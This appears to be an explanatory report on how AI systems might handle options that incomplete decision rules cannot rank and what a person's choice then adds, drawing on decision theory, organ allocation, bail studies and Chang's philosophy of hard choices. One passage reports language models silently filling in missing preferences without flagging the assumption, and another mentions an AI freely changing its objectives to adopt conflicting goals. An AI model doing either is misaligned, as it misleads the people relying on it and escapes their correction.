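# Human choice among options that no decision rule can rank

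## What a decision rule can leave undecided

A decision rule is a procedure for comparing options. Some rules rank every pair of options, usually by giving each option a single number. Others are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs they neither place one option above the other nor count the two as equal. Economists have long used incomplete rules because they require so little information about what people want, and designers of AI systems have adopted them for much the same reason. But a system that follows an incomplete rule will sometimes face two options without being told which to take. It can then pass the choice to a person. Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about what the person's answer adds.

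An AI planning a town's flood defences might have to choose between two plans. Plan A would protect 40 homes for certain. Plan B would have a 50% chance of protecting 100 homes and a 50% chance of protecting none. The plans are otherwise identical, and protecting more homes is always better than protecting fewer.

The familiar rule of maximising the expected number of homes protected selects plan B, which protects 50 on average, over plan A, which protects 40 for certain. But many sensible people would choose the certain 40, and the usual axioms of rational choice allow this. As the philosopher Christian Tarsney explains in *Exceeding Expectations* (2019), those axioms require a person only to maximise the expectation of some increasing function of the good at stake, and that function can reflect any attitude to risk. A designer who does not know how cautious the town is therefore has a reason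 to give the AI a weaker rule.

### First-order stochastic dominance

Option X first-order stochastically dominates option Y when, for every level of outcome, X gives at least as high a chance of reaching it, and for some level a higher one. In symbols, X dominates Y if and only if

Pr(X ≥ z) ≥ Pr(Y ≥ z) for every z, and Pr(X ≥ z) > Pr(Y ≥ z) for at least one z,

where Pr(X ≥ z) is the probability that X yields an outcome at least as good as z. An option that no available alternative dominates is undominated.

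Tarsney illustrates the rule with two tickets on the toss of a fair coin. The Heads ticket pays $1 on heads and nothing on tails; the Tails ticket pays $2 on tails and nothing on heads. Neither ticket pays more in both cases, but the Tails ticket dominates because the two are equally likely to pay at least $1 and only the Tails ticket can pay $2. Hardly anyone disputes that a rational person should reject a dominated option. However good an outcome someone hopes for, the dominating option is at least as likely to produce one that good.

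To apply the rule to the flood plans, take each number of homes as a threshold and compare the chances of reaching it.

| Threshold | Chance under plan A | Chance under plan B | Higher chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0 homes | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| At least 1 home, and so on up to 40 | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| At least 41 homes, and so on up to 100 | 0 | 0.5 | B |

Plan A is ahead at every threshold from 1 to 40, so B does not dominate A. Plan B is ahead at every threshold from 41 to 100, so A does not dominate B. Both plans are undominated. (The discrete form of the rule in *A Random Rule Model* (2026) shortens the work: it is enough to check the outcomes that can actually occur, here 0, 40 and 100 homes.)

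First-order dominance cannot rank the two plans because it uses only one fact about preferences, that more is better. Levy (2016), in *Stochastic Dominance Decision Rules*, explains that with full information about an investor's preferences one can compute the expected utility of every option and order them all, but partial information yields only a partial ordering. Let u(n) be the value a person places on protecting n homes. That person prefers plan A when u(40) is greater than ½u(100) + ½u(0). If u(n) = n, plan A is worth 40 and plan B is worth 50, so the person prefers B. If u(n) = √n, so that each further home counts for less than the one before, A is worth about 6.3 and B is worth 5, so the person prefers A. Both functions rise with n but rank the plans differently, and the rule can rank a pair only when all rising functions rank it the same way.

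A designer could add assumptions to rank more options. Second-order stochastic dominance also assumes that u is concave, which excludes people who seek out risk. It ranks a guaranteed 50 homes above plan B, which first-order dominance cannot do. But it still cannot rank A and B, because both functions above are concave (a straight line counts) and rank the plans differently. The assumption may also be false of the people concerned. According to *Dynamic stochastic multi-attribute group decision-making based on fractional-order stochastic dominance criteria* (2026), most decision-makers may avoid risk at some levels of wealth and seek it at others.

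### Incomparability, equality and ignorance

The small-improvement test distinguishes a missing ranking from a tie by slightly improving one option and comparing again. Suppose plan A+ is certain to protect 41 homes. It dominates plan A because A never reaches 41 homes and the two plans match at every other threshold. But A+ is more likely than plan B to reach each threshold from 1 to 41 homes and less likely to reach each one from 42 to 100, so the rule still does not rank A+ and B. If A and B were equal, any plan better than A would also be better than B. A+ is better than A but not better than B, so A and B are not equal. They are incomparable under first-order stochastic dominance, meaning that the rule neither ranks them nor counts them as equal.

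Under this rule, a plan that protects between 1 and 99 homes for certain is incomparable with plan B, and the certain plan dominates only when it protects all 100. Yet hardly anyone would hesitate to choose 99 homes for certain over a coin toss for 100. A person can have a clear preference between two options that the rule can't rank, so it matters whether the gap is in the rule's ranking or the person's.

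People's preferences may have gaps too. The completeness axiom rules out such gaps by assuming that, of any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Drago, Mussi and colleagues note in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) that von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose theorem made expected utility the standard theory, disputed the axiom, and that Robert Aumann studied utility without it in 1962. Drago and colleagues let a person comparing two options give any of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. The usual methods for training AI on human comparisons don't allow the last answer, and engineers commonly discard such cases.

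When the small-improvement test concerns a person's values, it becomes an argument, which Andersson and Hsieh (2025) set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Suppose neither of two options is better than the other. If a slightly improved version of the first is better than the first but still not better than the second, then the original two were not equal. Joseph Raz's example compares a successful career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. A slightly better legal career still does not seem better than the musical one. R. Duncan Luce had published an earlier version about preferences in 1958, which he credited to Howard Raiffa, and the philosopher Ruth Chang later gave the argument its name.

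Every premise about the flood plans is arithmetic, but each premise about the two careers rests on a judgement, and critics have disputed those judgements. Perhaps one career is better and we don't know enough to tell which. Or perhaps "better" is vague in the way "bald" is, so that it is indeterminate which of the usual relations holds between the careers; John Broome is the most influential defender of this view. Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they are not equal, but thinks they can still be on a par, a fourth way of being comparable. These disputes don't affect the rule, whose gaps anyone can verify from a table of probabilities, but they bear on whether the person choosing has a gap as well.

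Incomparability also differs from ignorance of the facts, although risk makes the two harder to distinguish. In the flood case, the AI knows the odds exactly, and another survey of the river would not change them. If the AI knew whether plan B would work, it could choose, since plan B is better than plan A if it works and worse if it fails. Without that knowledge, it has no instruction about how much risk the town should bear for the chance of 60 more homes.

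In other cases, even perfect foresight would not help. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Kangyu Wang (2025) discusses Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying home with his elderly mother. If the student knew exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how miserable his leaving would make his mother, he might still prefer neither option. Like most philosophers in the field, Wang thinks the difficulty lies in the values, but acknowledges that a minority attribute it to ignorance.

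### Gaps between several objectives

Sartre's student cares about two things, which is enough to leave some options unranked even when no risk is involved. The standard rule for several objectives is Pareto dominance, under which one option dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Three apples and four oranges dominate two apples and four oranges. But neither three apples and four oranges nor one apple and seven oranges dominates the other, so the rule does not rank them.

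Wang warns against reading too much into such a result, because the options a rule cannot rank include easy choices and ties as well as hard choices. Neither of those last two bundles dominates the other, and a shopper may be exactly indifferent between them, find them incomparable, or strongly prefer one. Wang's extreme example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. If cake counts as an objective at all, neither option Pareto dominates the other, yet nobody finds the choice hard.

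Wang's real case comes from medicine. When a deceased donor's liver becomes available, a policy has to fix how far it may travel. Broad sharing sends organs to the sickest patients anywhere in the country and evens out access between regions, but it lengthens journeys and raises the risk of damage to the organ. Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, simulated hundreds of possible policies from seven families, using US waiting-list and donor records from 2010 and 2011. One family ranks most patients by a simple score:

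score = medical urgency − λ × distance from the donor hospital.

Suppose one patient has an urgency of 35 and is 500 miles away, while another has an urgency of 30 and is 100 miles away. If λ is 0.01 per mile, their scores are 30 and 29, so the distant patient comes first. If λ is 0.02, their scores are 25 and 28, so the closer patient comes first. If λ is zero, patients are ranked nationally by urgency alone.

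For every policy the team recorded the number of deaths, the variation in access between regions and the distance organs travelled. A policy can be discarded if another did at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. The remaining policies form what economists call the efficient frontier, along which improving one measure means worsening another. Bertsimas and colleagues left the choice among these to the policy community. Somebody therefore still has to choose a policy by setting λ, which the frontier does not determine. The formula then ranks the candidates for each organ without further human choice.

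The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which oversees transplantation in the United States, has built this division of labour into its procedures. A lung allocation policy designed with the help of such frontiers has been in force since March 2023. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues explain in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* that the software could not compute the right weights because the criteria measure very different things in different units, and because the weights ought to express the community's judgement of how much each criterion matters.

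McDermott and Balfour (2024), in *Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines Update, Summer 2024*, describe a dashboard that uses machine learning to predict the results of thousands of liver allocation policies. In their invented example, increasing the weight on urgency by 10% cuts deaths and removals from the waiting list by 15% but lengthens the median journey by 25%. The committee must decide whether that trade is worthwhile, and OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines* invited the public to help rank the criteria. OPTN (2025) records that the committee learned in July 2025 that the federal health agency in charge had ordered the work paused but not cancelled. The agency wanted the network to deal first with organs that are allocated outside the official order of patients, according to HRSA's *Modernization in Action*.

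Risk and multiple objectives can also occur together. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a municipality that relies on solar power and must build either a gas plant or a battery store. It wants low emissions and a reliable supply, both are uncertain, and it will build only once. The paper's planning method extends first-order stochastic dominance to several objectives. The AI computes the undominated courses of action, the user selects one, and the AI carries it out. Hayes and colleagues assume that the user has a utility function all along, but that it is unknown until the user makes the selection. On that assumption, the options are left unranked only because the planner doesn't know the user's utility function. According to *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023), other systems apply dominance when they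 act instead of using it to draw up a list of options.

### What an AI can do with an unranked pair

An AI first has to notice that a pair is unranked, and Wang argues that current designs are bad at this. A system that adds up weighted scores will always produce a winner or an exact tie, because the weights make every pair comparable. Language models often fill in missing preferences. Hosseini, Khanna and Xiyuan Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles that person would prefer. When the ranking didn't settle the answer, all four nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even if it held only that item and the other held 20. They rarely flagged this as an assumption. On a different task, GPT-5.2 made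 the opposite mistake by calling pairs incomparable when a chain of stated preferences ranked them.

Wang sketches a remedy but does not claim to have tested it. The system would have several reward models, each with slightly different weights that a reasonable person could accept, and would form a preference only when all of them gave the same ranking. The two functions used earlier for the flood plans, u(n) = n and u(n) = √n, can serve as a small panel. Both rank a certain plan above plan B if it protects 51 or more homes, and below plan B if it protects 24 or fewer. From 26 to 49 homes, their rankings conflict. This range includes both 40 and 41, so plan A and plan B remain incomparable and pass the small-improvement test. The range is also much narrower than the one dominance leaves undecided, which runs from 1 to 99.

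Wang lists three things an AI can do once it has identified an unranked pair: defer to a person, pick at random, or change its own objectives until it has a preference. Wang thinks people do roughly the last of these when they resolve a hard choice by deliberating.

An AI that cannot rank its options could defer to a human, choose at random or change its objectives, but each approach has drawbacks. Deferral takes time, and a self-driving car that handed every such choice to its driver would defeat its own purpose and put people in danger. A random pick is fast, uses few resources and is perhaps fairer, but Wang considers it inappropriate when the stakes are high. It also cuts the causal link between the agent's internal states and its actions, which makes it harder to hold the agent accountable. Wang knows of no technology that would let an AI change its objectives as autonomously as people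 do, and an AI with that freedom might adopt goals that conflict with ours.

The flood planner has time to ask. Suppose it defers to the town's flood officer, and she names plan A. There are four views of what her answer adds. On the first, it reveals values that the rule left out, including tacit values, which she may be unable to state. On Chang's view, the officer can create a new reason for plan A by committing herself to some feature of it, such as its certainty. A third view, which fits Tarsney's theory that any undominated option is permissible, is that she picks arbitrarily, without a reason for taking A over B. On the fourth view, her answer supplies authority rather than information, and the AI should now build plan A because someone entitled to decide has chosen it.

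## The view that the human choice reveals values the rule left out

The flood officer may have picked plan A because she preferred it all along. On this view, she has preferences beyond the one that first-order stochastic dominance uses, and her choice is evidence of them. Financial economists and decision analysts have made much the same assumption since about 1970. When they know only part of what a client wants, they use stochastic dominance to remove the options that every client would reject. The client's choice among the rest then supplies some of the missing information.

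### Dominance as a filter

The practice works because first-order dominance ranks a pair of options exactly when all rising utility functions agree on the ranking, as the flood plans illustrated. *Stochastic Dominance and Prospect Dominance with Subjective Weighting Functions* (Levy and Wiener, 1998) states this as a theorem about investors. A financial adviser can therefore rule out a dominated investment before asking the client anything, since no client who wants more money would choose it. Possible clients would disagree about the remaining investments, and the adviser doesn't yet know this client's preferences.

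Selecting the best portfolio from the undominated ones typically takes more information about the investor than dominance rules assume, as Post explains in *Testing for Stochastic Dominance with Diversification Possibilities* (2001). Post also shows that when investors can divide their money freely among assets, a portfolio is undominated under second-order dominance if and only if it is the best available under some risk-averse utility function. Post tests a portfolio by using linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to search for such a function, built from straight segments. So whichever undominated portfolio a client chooses, at least one attitude to risk would explain the choice.

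Liesiö, Kallio and Argyris (2023), in *Incomplete risk-preference information in portfolio decision analysis*, used the filter to question the client. In one demonstration, an organisation had 50 candidate projects and a budget for a third of their total cost. Each project's value depended on which of eight scenarios occurred. The team generated the projects at random because the real case behind the example had only 24. They found 341 affordable combinations that were undominated under second-order dominance. Nineteen projects appeared in all of them and 14 in none. A manager who does not seek out risk could therefore decide on 33 of the 50 projects without telling anyone how cautious she is.

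Her attitude to risk mattered only for the other 17. To learn about it, the analyst shows her two combinations at a time and asks which she prefers. Each answer rules out the utility functions that conflict with it, and a combination drops out once no remaining function makes it the best. Liesiö and colleagues simulated a manager with a fixed, risk-averse utility function. After two answers, only eight projects were still in doubt, and any remaining combination would have given her more than 99% of the expected utility of the best one. It took 19 answers to get down to a single combination, apparently because several combinations had very similar outcomes.

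A first-order filter still works when people misjudge or distort probabilities. Levy and Wiener note that people shown the same odds in experiments often act as if the odds were different, each in their own way. An investor might square every cumulative probability (the chance of getting a given amount or less), which makes bad outcomes seem less likely. Such distortions preserve first-order dominance as long as they apply to every option alike and never reverse the order of two probabilities. If one plan is no more likely than another to fall short of any threshold, squaring both probabilities doesn't change that.

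Second-order dominance is less reliable when people distort probabilities. It ranks a guaranteed 50 homes above plan B, but someone who squares cumulative probabilities treats plan B's 50% chance of failure as 25%. To that person, plan B protects 75 homes on average, so they would prefer it to the guaranteed 50 if they were indifferent to risk. A stronger filter leaves the client fewer options but is more likely to remove one the client wanted. Xu and Liesiö (2026) have extended the use of dominance conditions designed for clients who follow cumulative prospect theory, an account of choice in which people distort cumulative probabilities.

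### How much one answer reveals

The flood example can show how much information an answer adds. The calculations are original to this report. Suppose the AI assumes that the officer values protecting x homes at x^a, where a is an unknown exponent between 0 and 1. If a = 1, she cares only about the average number of homes protected. The lower the exponent, the more cautious she is. The functions u(n) = n and u(n) = √n from the earlier example correspond to a = 1 and a = 0.5.

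Plan A is then worth 40^a to her and plan B is worth ½ × 100^a. If she chooses A because it is worth at least as much to her, then:

40^a ≥ ½ × 100^a

0.4^a ≥ 0.5 (dividing both sides by 100^a)

a × ln 0.4 ≥ ln 0.5 (taking logarithms)

a ≤ ln 0.5 / ln 0.4 ≈ 0.756 (dividing by ln 0.4, which is negative and so reverses the inequality).

Her answer rules out every exponent above 0.756, including a = 1. If she had named plan B, the exponent would have to lie between 0.756 and 1.

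Information theory measures such an answer in bits. One bit is the information in a reliable answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose that before asking, the AI considers every exponent between 0 and 1 equally likely. It then expects the officer to name plan A with probability 0.756 and plan B with probability 0.244. The average information in her answer is

−0.756 × log₂ 0.756 − 0.244 × log₂ 0.244 ≈ 0.305 + 0.496 ≈ 0.80 bits.

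The average is below one bit because the AI already expected her to name plan A. That answer gives it only about 0.40 bits, while the more surprising plan B would have given it about 2.04 bits.

If she names the plan she likes less 20% of the time, the probability that she names A becomes 0.756 × 0.8 + 0.244 × 0.2 ≈ 0.654, and the AI's uncertainty about her answer, by the same formula, is 0.93 bits. But part of that uncertainty is about whether she will make a mistake, not about her values. An AI that knew her exponent exactly would still have 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so her answer gives only about 0.21 bits of information about the exponent. If she tosses a coin, knowing her exponent would not help predict her answer, so the answer carries no information about the exponent.

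| How the officer answers | Chance she names A | Uncertainty about her answer | Uncertainty if the AI knew her exponent | Information about her exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correctly | 0.756 | 0.80 bits | 0 bits | 0.80 bits |
| Wrongly 20% of the time | 0.654 | 0.93 bits | 0.72 bits | 0.21 bits |
| By tossing a coin | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

An error rate of one in five therefore removes about three-quarters of the information, so it is important to know how noisy people's answers are.

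Even a reliable answer gives the AI no information if the AI could have predicted it. First-order dominance does not rank a guaranteed 99 homes against plan B, but an officer who preferred plan B would need an exponent of at least ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, or about 69. Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "all" and preferred by "most" decision makers*, attribute such failures to rank options to extreme utility functions that presumably few investors have. They propose "almost stochastic dominance" rules, which can rank a pair when most decision makers would agree, even if a few extreme ones would not. In the flood model, every exponent between 0 and 1 favours a guarantee of more than 50 homes over plan B, so asking the officer about such a pair would yield zero bits of information.

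A useful answer can let the AI predict choices it has not asked about. If the AI assumes that utility has the form x^a, only the ratio between the outcomes matters, so it will infer that someone who prefers 40 homes to an even chance of 100 also prefers 400 to an even chance of 1,000. But real people may be more cautious when more is at stake, which would make the prediction false.

### Attitudes to risk, missing values and missing facts

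The calculation treats plan A's certainty as the only reason to choose it. But the officer might have had another reason, and the AI would learn the wrong lesson if it mistook that reason for caution.

Suppose she has no aversion to risk, so that if she counts only homes, plan B is worth 50 homes to her and plan A is worth 40. The homes that plan A would protect include a village with a long history, which plan B would not protect. If preserving that history matters more to her than saving ten more homes, she will choose plan A, for a reason missing from the AI's description of the outcomes, which counted only homes.

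Or suppose she cares only about the number of homes but has heard that the firm supplying plan B's floodgates is unreliable. If she thinks plan B has less than a 40% chance of working, she expects it to protect fewer than 40 homes on average. She will again name plan A, this time because she knows something the AI doesn't.

| Why she names plan A | What the AI should infer | Where the lesson applies |
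|---|---|---|
| She is cautious | Her exponent is at most 0.756 | Other choices involving risk |
| She values the village's history | Saving the village is worth more than 10 homes to her | Choices affecting the village and perhaps similar places |
| She doubts the floodgates | Plan B has less than a 40% chance of working | Other plans that depend on the same firm |

If an AI misread her concern for the village as caution, it would later recommend cautious plans even in places with no historic village. If it misread her doubts about the floodgates as caution, it would also recommend cautious plans later, and it would keep trusting the firm.

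Missing values and missing facts can also make the filter discard a plan it should keep. Imagine another plan that is certain to protect 41 homes but would flood the village. Judged by homes alone, it dominates plan A, so the AI would discard plan A before the officer saw it. A missing fact can have the same effect. The theorem about distorted probabilities covers only changes that affect all options alike, and Levy and Wiener point out that news about a single company does not affect all options alike. Neither does news about one supplier's floodgates. An officer who sees only the undominated plans can reveal her attitude to risk, but she may have no chance to supply a missing value or correct a probability. To do that, she would need to see which plans the AI discarded and why.

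Sometimes caution can't fully explain the officer's choice. Suppose plan C has a 25% chance of protecting 100 homes, a 50% chance of protecting 39 and a 25% chance of protecting none. Neither A nor B dominates C, since C is more likely than A to protect 100 homes and more likely than B to protect at least 39. But tossing a coin to decide between A and B would give the same chances as C, with 40 homes in place of 39. Any utility function that rises with the number of homes protected therefore gives C a lower expected utility than the average of A and B, and so a lower one than the better of the two. If the officer chooses C, no attitude to risk within expected utility theory explains her choice. Either she has made a mistake or the AI's description of the plans is missing something.

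### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

If the officer cares about the village and the designer merely forgot to ask, the officer can say so and the designer can add that value to the rule. The designer can't add a tacit value this way, because the officer can't state it.

Michael Polanyi gave the best-known account of a similar idea about knowledge. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with skills. People who can ride a bicycle generally can't explain how they keep their balance, and some cycle perfectly well with an entirely wrong idea of how they do it. Polanyi explains this by distinguishing focal knowing, in which we attend to a thing directly, from subsidiary knowing, in which we rely on our awareness of it while attending to something else. The cyclist attends to the ride and relies on many small muscular movements without being able to say what they are.

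We recognise faces in the same way, by features that we can't list, and any description we give would fit millions of other people. Polanyi describes a British police file of 550 facial characteristics, such as eyes, lips and chins, from which a witness selected the closest matches. The resulting picture could serve only as one clue among others. Yet a witness who fails to recognise someone even from a photograph may pick that person out at an identification parade.

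Like the witness, the flood officer may be able to recognise the better plan when she sees both but unable to list what makes it better. This is a good reason for an AI to show her real options instead of asking her to weight homes, history and risk. She might choose each weight in good faith and still get the wrong overall result, as can happen with the police's composite picture.

Her explanation of her choice may also be unreliable. Polanyi describes an experiment by Lazarus and McLeary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants came to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong ones when questioned. If the officer's choices work like this, she could make a sound choice and still give a mistaken account of it to an AI that asked for her reasons.

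Tacit knowledge can become at least partly explicit. Studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and people in experiments like the one with syllables could readily notice the cues once someone pointed them out. But Polanyi thought such analysis is always incomplete. A learner who has practised all the parts of a skill still has to discover how to combine them, and concentrating on the parts disrupts the performance. Similarly, an AI might extract a useful list of the officer's values from her past choices without being able to reproduce her judgement.

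But the analogy has a weak point. Cyclists who lack the skill fall off, and the shock shows whether a participant anticipated it correctly. No comparable event would show that the officer has misjudged what a village's history is worth, so her tacit values, if she has any, are much harder to tell from a passing mood.

### Evidence from people who override algorithms

When a decision has a measurable result, researchers can check whether people add useful information. In bail decisions, for example, a judge decides whether a defendant goes free before trial, often with the help of an algorithm that predicts the risk of misconduct. The judge may override the algorithm and may know things it does not take into account.

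Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges received risk scores and a recommendation, along with information that the algorithm didn't use, such as a detailed description of the charges and signs of mental illness. They overrode 18% of the recommendations overall, including 12% of those for release and 54% of those for detention.

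A judge might override the algorithm because her values make her more lenient, or because she disagrees with it about the facts of who is dangerous. To isolate the factual disagreement, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, starting with those who had the lowest risk scores. If a judge differed from the algorithm only in leniency, the defendants she released would have the same rate of misconduct as those this algorithm released, and if she was better at predicting misconduct, their rate would be lower.

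Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if they had been released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues could therefore use differences between stricter and more lenient judges to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if everyone below a given risk score had been released.

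On average, the judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random. But about 10% outperformed the algorithm, and the evidence suggests they did so by making good use of information it lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave much more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

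The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the case before them. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the research, they released fewer people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent felony while awaiting trial. Their release rate fell by as much as about 12 percentage points. The better judges showed no such pattern.

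The studies from other fields that Angelova and colleagues review also have mixed results. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations made worse hires. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that most departures from medical guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than others to follow guidelines on medication, possibly because they knew more.

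People's decisions can also reflect the algorithm's advice instead of their own knowledge. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the recommendations reduced the judges' liability for mistakes. If an AI hints at which option it favours when it defers to a person, it may therefore learn little from the person's agreement.

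These results are evidence against the assumption that a person who gives an answer must know something useful. We can learn much less from them about values, because a conflict between values has no measurable outcome of the kind that bail decisions have. The law allows the judges in the study to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Angelova and colleagues call this aim "narrow and measurable" and warn that their comparison is hard to make for sentencing or college admissions, where people may pursue several aims at once.

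The flood officer's choice is like those harder cases. Investigators could later check whether she was right about the floodgates, but nothing that happened in the flood could show that she was wrong to prefer certainty or to value the village. Even if plan B would have worked, it does not follow that she should have accepted the risk. The AI referred the choice to her because its rule did not rank the plans, so there is also no algorithmic ranking to judge her choice against.

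### Whether enough answers would end the need to ask

If the officer's answers only reveal stable values that she already has, the AI should eventually learn them and stop asking. In the simple flood model, after she names plan A, the AI could ask whether she prefers a guaranteed 16 homes to plan B. An officer with an exponent of about 0.378 would be indifferent, so a reliable answer would cut the remaining range of possible exponents in half. Ten such questions would fix her exponent to within 0.001. The AI would then have what Levy's *Stochastic Dominance Decision Rules* calls full information on preferences, and it could rank every plan of this kind by itself.

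The portfolio research suggests that a few answers can also greatly reduce the possible loss in more realistic problems. In a second demonstration, Liesiö and colleagues used monthly returns from 49 US industries and a sample of 500 undominated portfolios. They worked through all 1,024 possible sequences of answers to ten questions, rather than simulating one investor. After three answers, the most that an investor could lose in expected utility by staying with the current portfolio had fallen by more than 90%, whatever the answers were.

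A defender of the view can welcome this conclusion, since a financial adviser who has learned a client's preferences has done the job well. But the conclusion makes the human choice a temporary source of information, like a questionnaire that the client needs to complete only once. Anyone who thinks the AI should keep asking after it has learned the person's values needs another argument.

The process is quick whatever the answers are, even if the client chooses them by tossing a coin, so its speed is not evidence that she already held the values. Liesiö and colleagues assume that the client's answers fit at least one risk-averse utility function, and they suggest guaranteeing this by choosing each pair so that either answer would be consistent with the earlier ones. This is convenient for making recommendations, but it means the analyst never asks a question on which the client could contradict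 herself. A client who tossed a coin every time would still end up with a short list of portfolios and a fairly precise utility function, but neither would reflect her values.

To find out whether it is learning real preferences, an AI would have to ask some questions whose answers it thinks it already knows. If the officer prefers plan A's guaranteed 40 homes to plan B, she should also prefer a guaranteed 41. If she names plan B over the 41, she may have made a mistake, changed her mind, or never had a preference between a guarantee of about 40 homes and plan B. The small-improvement test is meant to detect this last case. Someone who finds both u(n) = n and u(n) = √n reasonable has no settled preference between plan B and any guarantee from 26 to 49 homes. If the AI forces her to choose and she names plan A, it will conclude that her exponent is at most 0.756, although she has no single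 exponent.

Even if the officer's values were stable, the AI might still need to ask her questions. A new plan might flood a cemetery or cut off a school, and an AI that knew her exponent exactly would still not know how much a cemetery matters to her. Local facts, such as a supplier's reliability, also change between cases. In both situations, the AI keeps asking because its description of the options is incomplete, even if the officer's preferences are complete.

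On this view, an AI will need to ask less and less about familiar choices but will go on asking about new ones. The view is much harder to apply to a person who knows all the relevant facts, has considered everything that matters to her and still does not prefer either option. She can name one if the AI insists, but she has no preference for her answer to reveal.

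## The view that the human choice creates a reason by commitment

Ruth Chang thinks that a person with no preference between the options can still choose for a good reason by creating one. *Hard Choices* (2017) discusses choices in which each option is better in some respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall, such as a choice between becoming a lawyer and becoming a philosopher. Chang writes that our reasons have then in some sense "run out". She argues that this happens because the options are on a par, meaning that we can compare them, but neither is better and they are not equal. In her view, the chooser can then commit to some feature of one option, which gives the chooser a new reason to take that option.

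If Chang is right, the flood officer's answer may report a reason she created when she decided, so no one could have uncovered it by asking her earlier.

### Why Chang thinks the options are on a par

Chang argues that lack of knowledge, the most common explanation of hard choices, doesn't explain all of them. In one example, you taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and have to say which tastes better to you right now, a question on which you are the authority. You may judge that neither does, and that whipped cream improves the pie without making it tastier to you than the sorbet. By the small-improvement test, the sorbet and the plain pie are not equally tasty to you, and no missing fact explains why. Chang makes the same point about a patient who must choose between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headache.

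Nobody has this kind of authority over which career would be best for them. But Chang thinks we need only "practical certainty", which is enough confidence to act on, given what is at stake. You need less confidence to be practically certain that you turned off the kitchen lights than that you didn't leave a baby in a hot car. Chang argues that you can be practically certain that neither of two careers is better and that they are not equal. A sceptic could accept this about desserts but doubt it about careers, because people are often wrong about which career will suit them.

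Chang also rejects the idea that a choice is hard because no common unit measures the values at stake. No unit measures both the pleasure of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement, yet the achievement clearly adds more to a person's life.

That leaves incomparability, which Chang defines more narrowly than many decision theorists do. For her, two options are incomparable only if no relation of comparison holds between them, so options on a par are comparable. She points out that people facing a hard choice sometimes rationally conclude that they have most reason to take one option. Joseph Raz thinks this can also happen when the options are incomparable, since wanting a pear can make it rational to choose the pear over an incomparable banana. Chang objects that if the desire was relevant from the start, Raz counts it twice, and if it wasn't, he has switched to a different choice.

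Chang adds that when options are incomparable we can only "plump" for one, which is not an exercise of reason. Yet people choose careers and spouses as rational agents. An opponent could answer that it is rational to take any option that is no worse than the alternatives. She replies that "not worse" justifies a choice only when it results from a comparison, not when comparison has failed.

Her positive account treats the difference in value between two options as having a direction and a size.

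| Relation | Does the difference favour one option? | Is the difference greater than zero? |
|---|---|---|
| One option is better | Yes | Yes |
| The options are equal | No | No |
| The options are on a par | No | Yes |

Chang thinks the last row is possible because values can differ in quality as well as quantity, whereas a difference in weight always favours one side. A thimbleful of sorbet gives less pleasure than a large slice of pie. But a bowl of sorbet and an ordinary slice of pie give pleasures that are similar in amount and very different in kind, since one is tart and refreshing and the other is sweet and comforting. She thinks these two conditions together are enough for parity.

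### Committing and drifting

Chang distinguishes given reasons, which come from facts outside the chooser's will, such as the fact that law pays well, from will-based reasons, which come from the chooser. When your given reasons for law and philosophy are on a par, you can commit to the financial security of a legal career, and that security becomes a will-based reason as well as a given one. You may then have most reason to be a lawyer, while someone in the same position who commits to intellectual excitement has most reason to be a philosopher. In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* (2009), Chang had already used acts of will to explain why some rational people have most reason to work on Wall Street and others to teach or scuba dive.

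On Chang's theory, we can create a reason by commitment only when the given reasons don't settle the choice. She thinks that Kantian theories, which trace all practical reasons to the will, struggle to explain why we can't will ourselves a reason to murder.

Unlike a promise, a commitment doesn't need another person to receive it. Promises also work through an existing principle that we have reason to do what we promised. *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013) opens with Harry, who is $50 short of the price of a Broadway ticket. You have no general reason to pay for other people's theatre tickets, but you may have one if Harry is your child or your friend. Chang argues that in committed relationships, the commitment itself makes a fact like Harry's being short of money a reason to help him.

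Commitments also don't bind people in the future. You can commit to a life with George and withdraw that commitment a moment later, although you may still have to keep any promises you made him in the meantime.

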